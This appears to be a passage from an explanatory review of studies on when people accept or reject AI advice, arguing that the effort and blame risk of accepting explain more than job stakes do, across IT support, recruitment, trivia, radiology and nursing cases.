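Stakes, expertise and accountability tend to rise together in a career. A senior IT worker handles more sensitive systems than a junior one, knows more about them and gets more of the blame when they fail. If she uses an AI tool less than the junior worker does, any of these differences could be the reason. An employer could separate their effects by giving the same staff tickets for a live server and for an isolated copy, and telling a random half of the staff that nobody will trace mistakes back to them.

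People also differ in whether they use AI. The IT workers volunteered, with strong encouragement from their managers, and the trivia teams chose which AIs to play with. The radiologists in the German screening programme could choose which examinations to read with the AI software. Random assignment avoids this self-selection in the experiments with recruiters and teacher applications, but those experiments did not vary the stakes.

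The tools also differed, with the IT tool showing a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster" and the trivia AIs explaining their answers. Trivia players also learned during the game which AIs were reliable. Evaluators in Ghana could not learn from the outcome while grading, because the interviews took place about a month after applications closed.

### Do graver jobs lead to less use of AI?

Wrong advice had its largest effect in intensive care cases, while people most clearly rejected good advice in the studies of IT support, vending machines and teacher recruitment. This is the opposite of what the under-use claim predicts, which is that people use AI less in jobs where mistakes do the most harm. The pattern is weak evidence, though, because the nursing students were not treating real patients and each study used a different kind of AI.

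The work or risk involved in accepting the advice seems to explain more. An IT worker who accepts a suggestion has to run a script that might break something, while declining only leaves a ticket open. A vending machine worker who accepts has more drinks to move. Evaluators in Ghana had already given a grade and could leave it unchanged. But a recruiter who accepts a recommendation has less to read. In all four cases, many people took the option that required less work or carried less risk of blame.

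If this explanation is right, people in the highest-stakes professions make different errors depending on whether the AI's output is a warning or a reassurance. A nurse who trusts a "low risk" label can move on to the next patient, while an alarm gives her more to do. Hospital staff could therefore reject too many alarms and accept too many reassurances. Fear of blame can instead lead them to heed alarms, since mock jurors are harshest on radiologists who ignore a correct warning.
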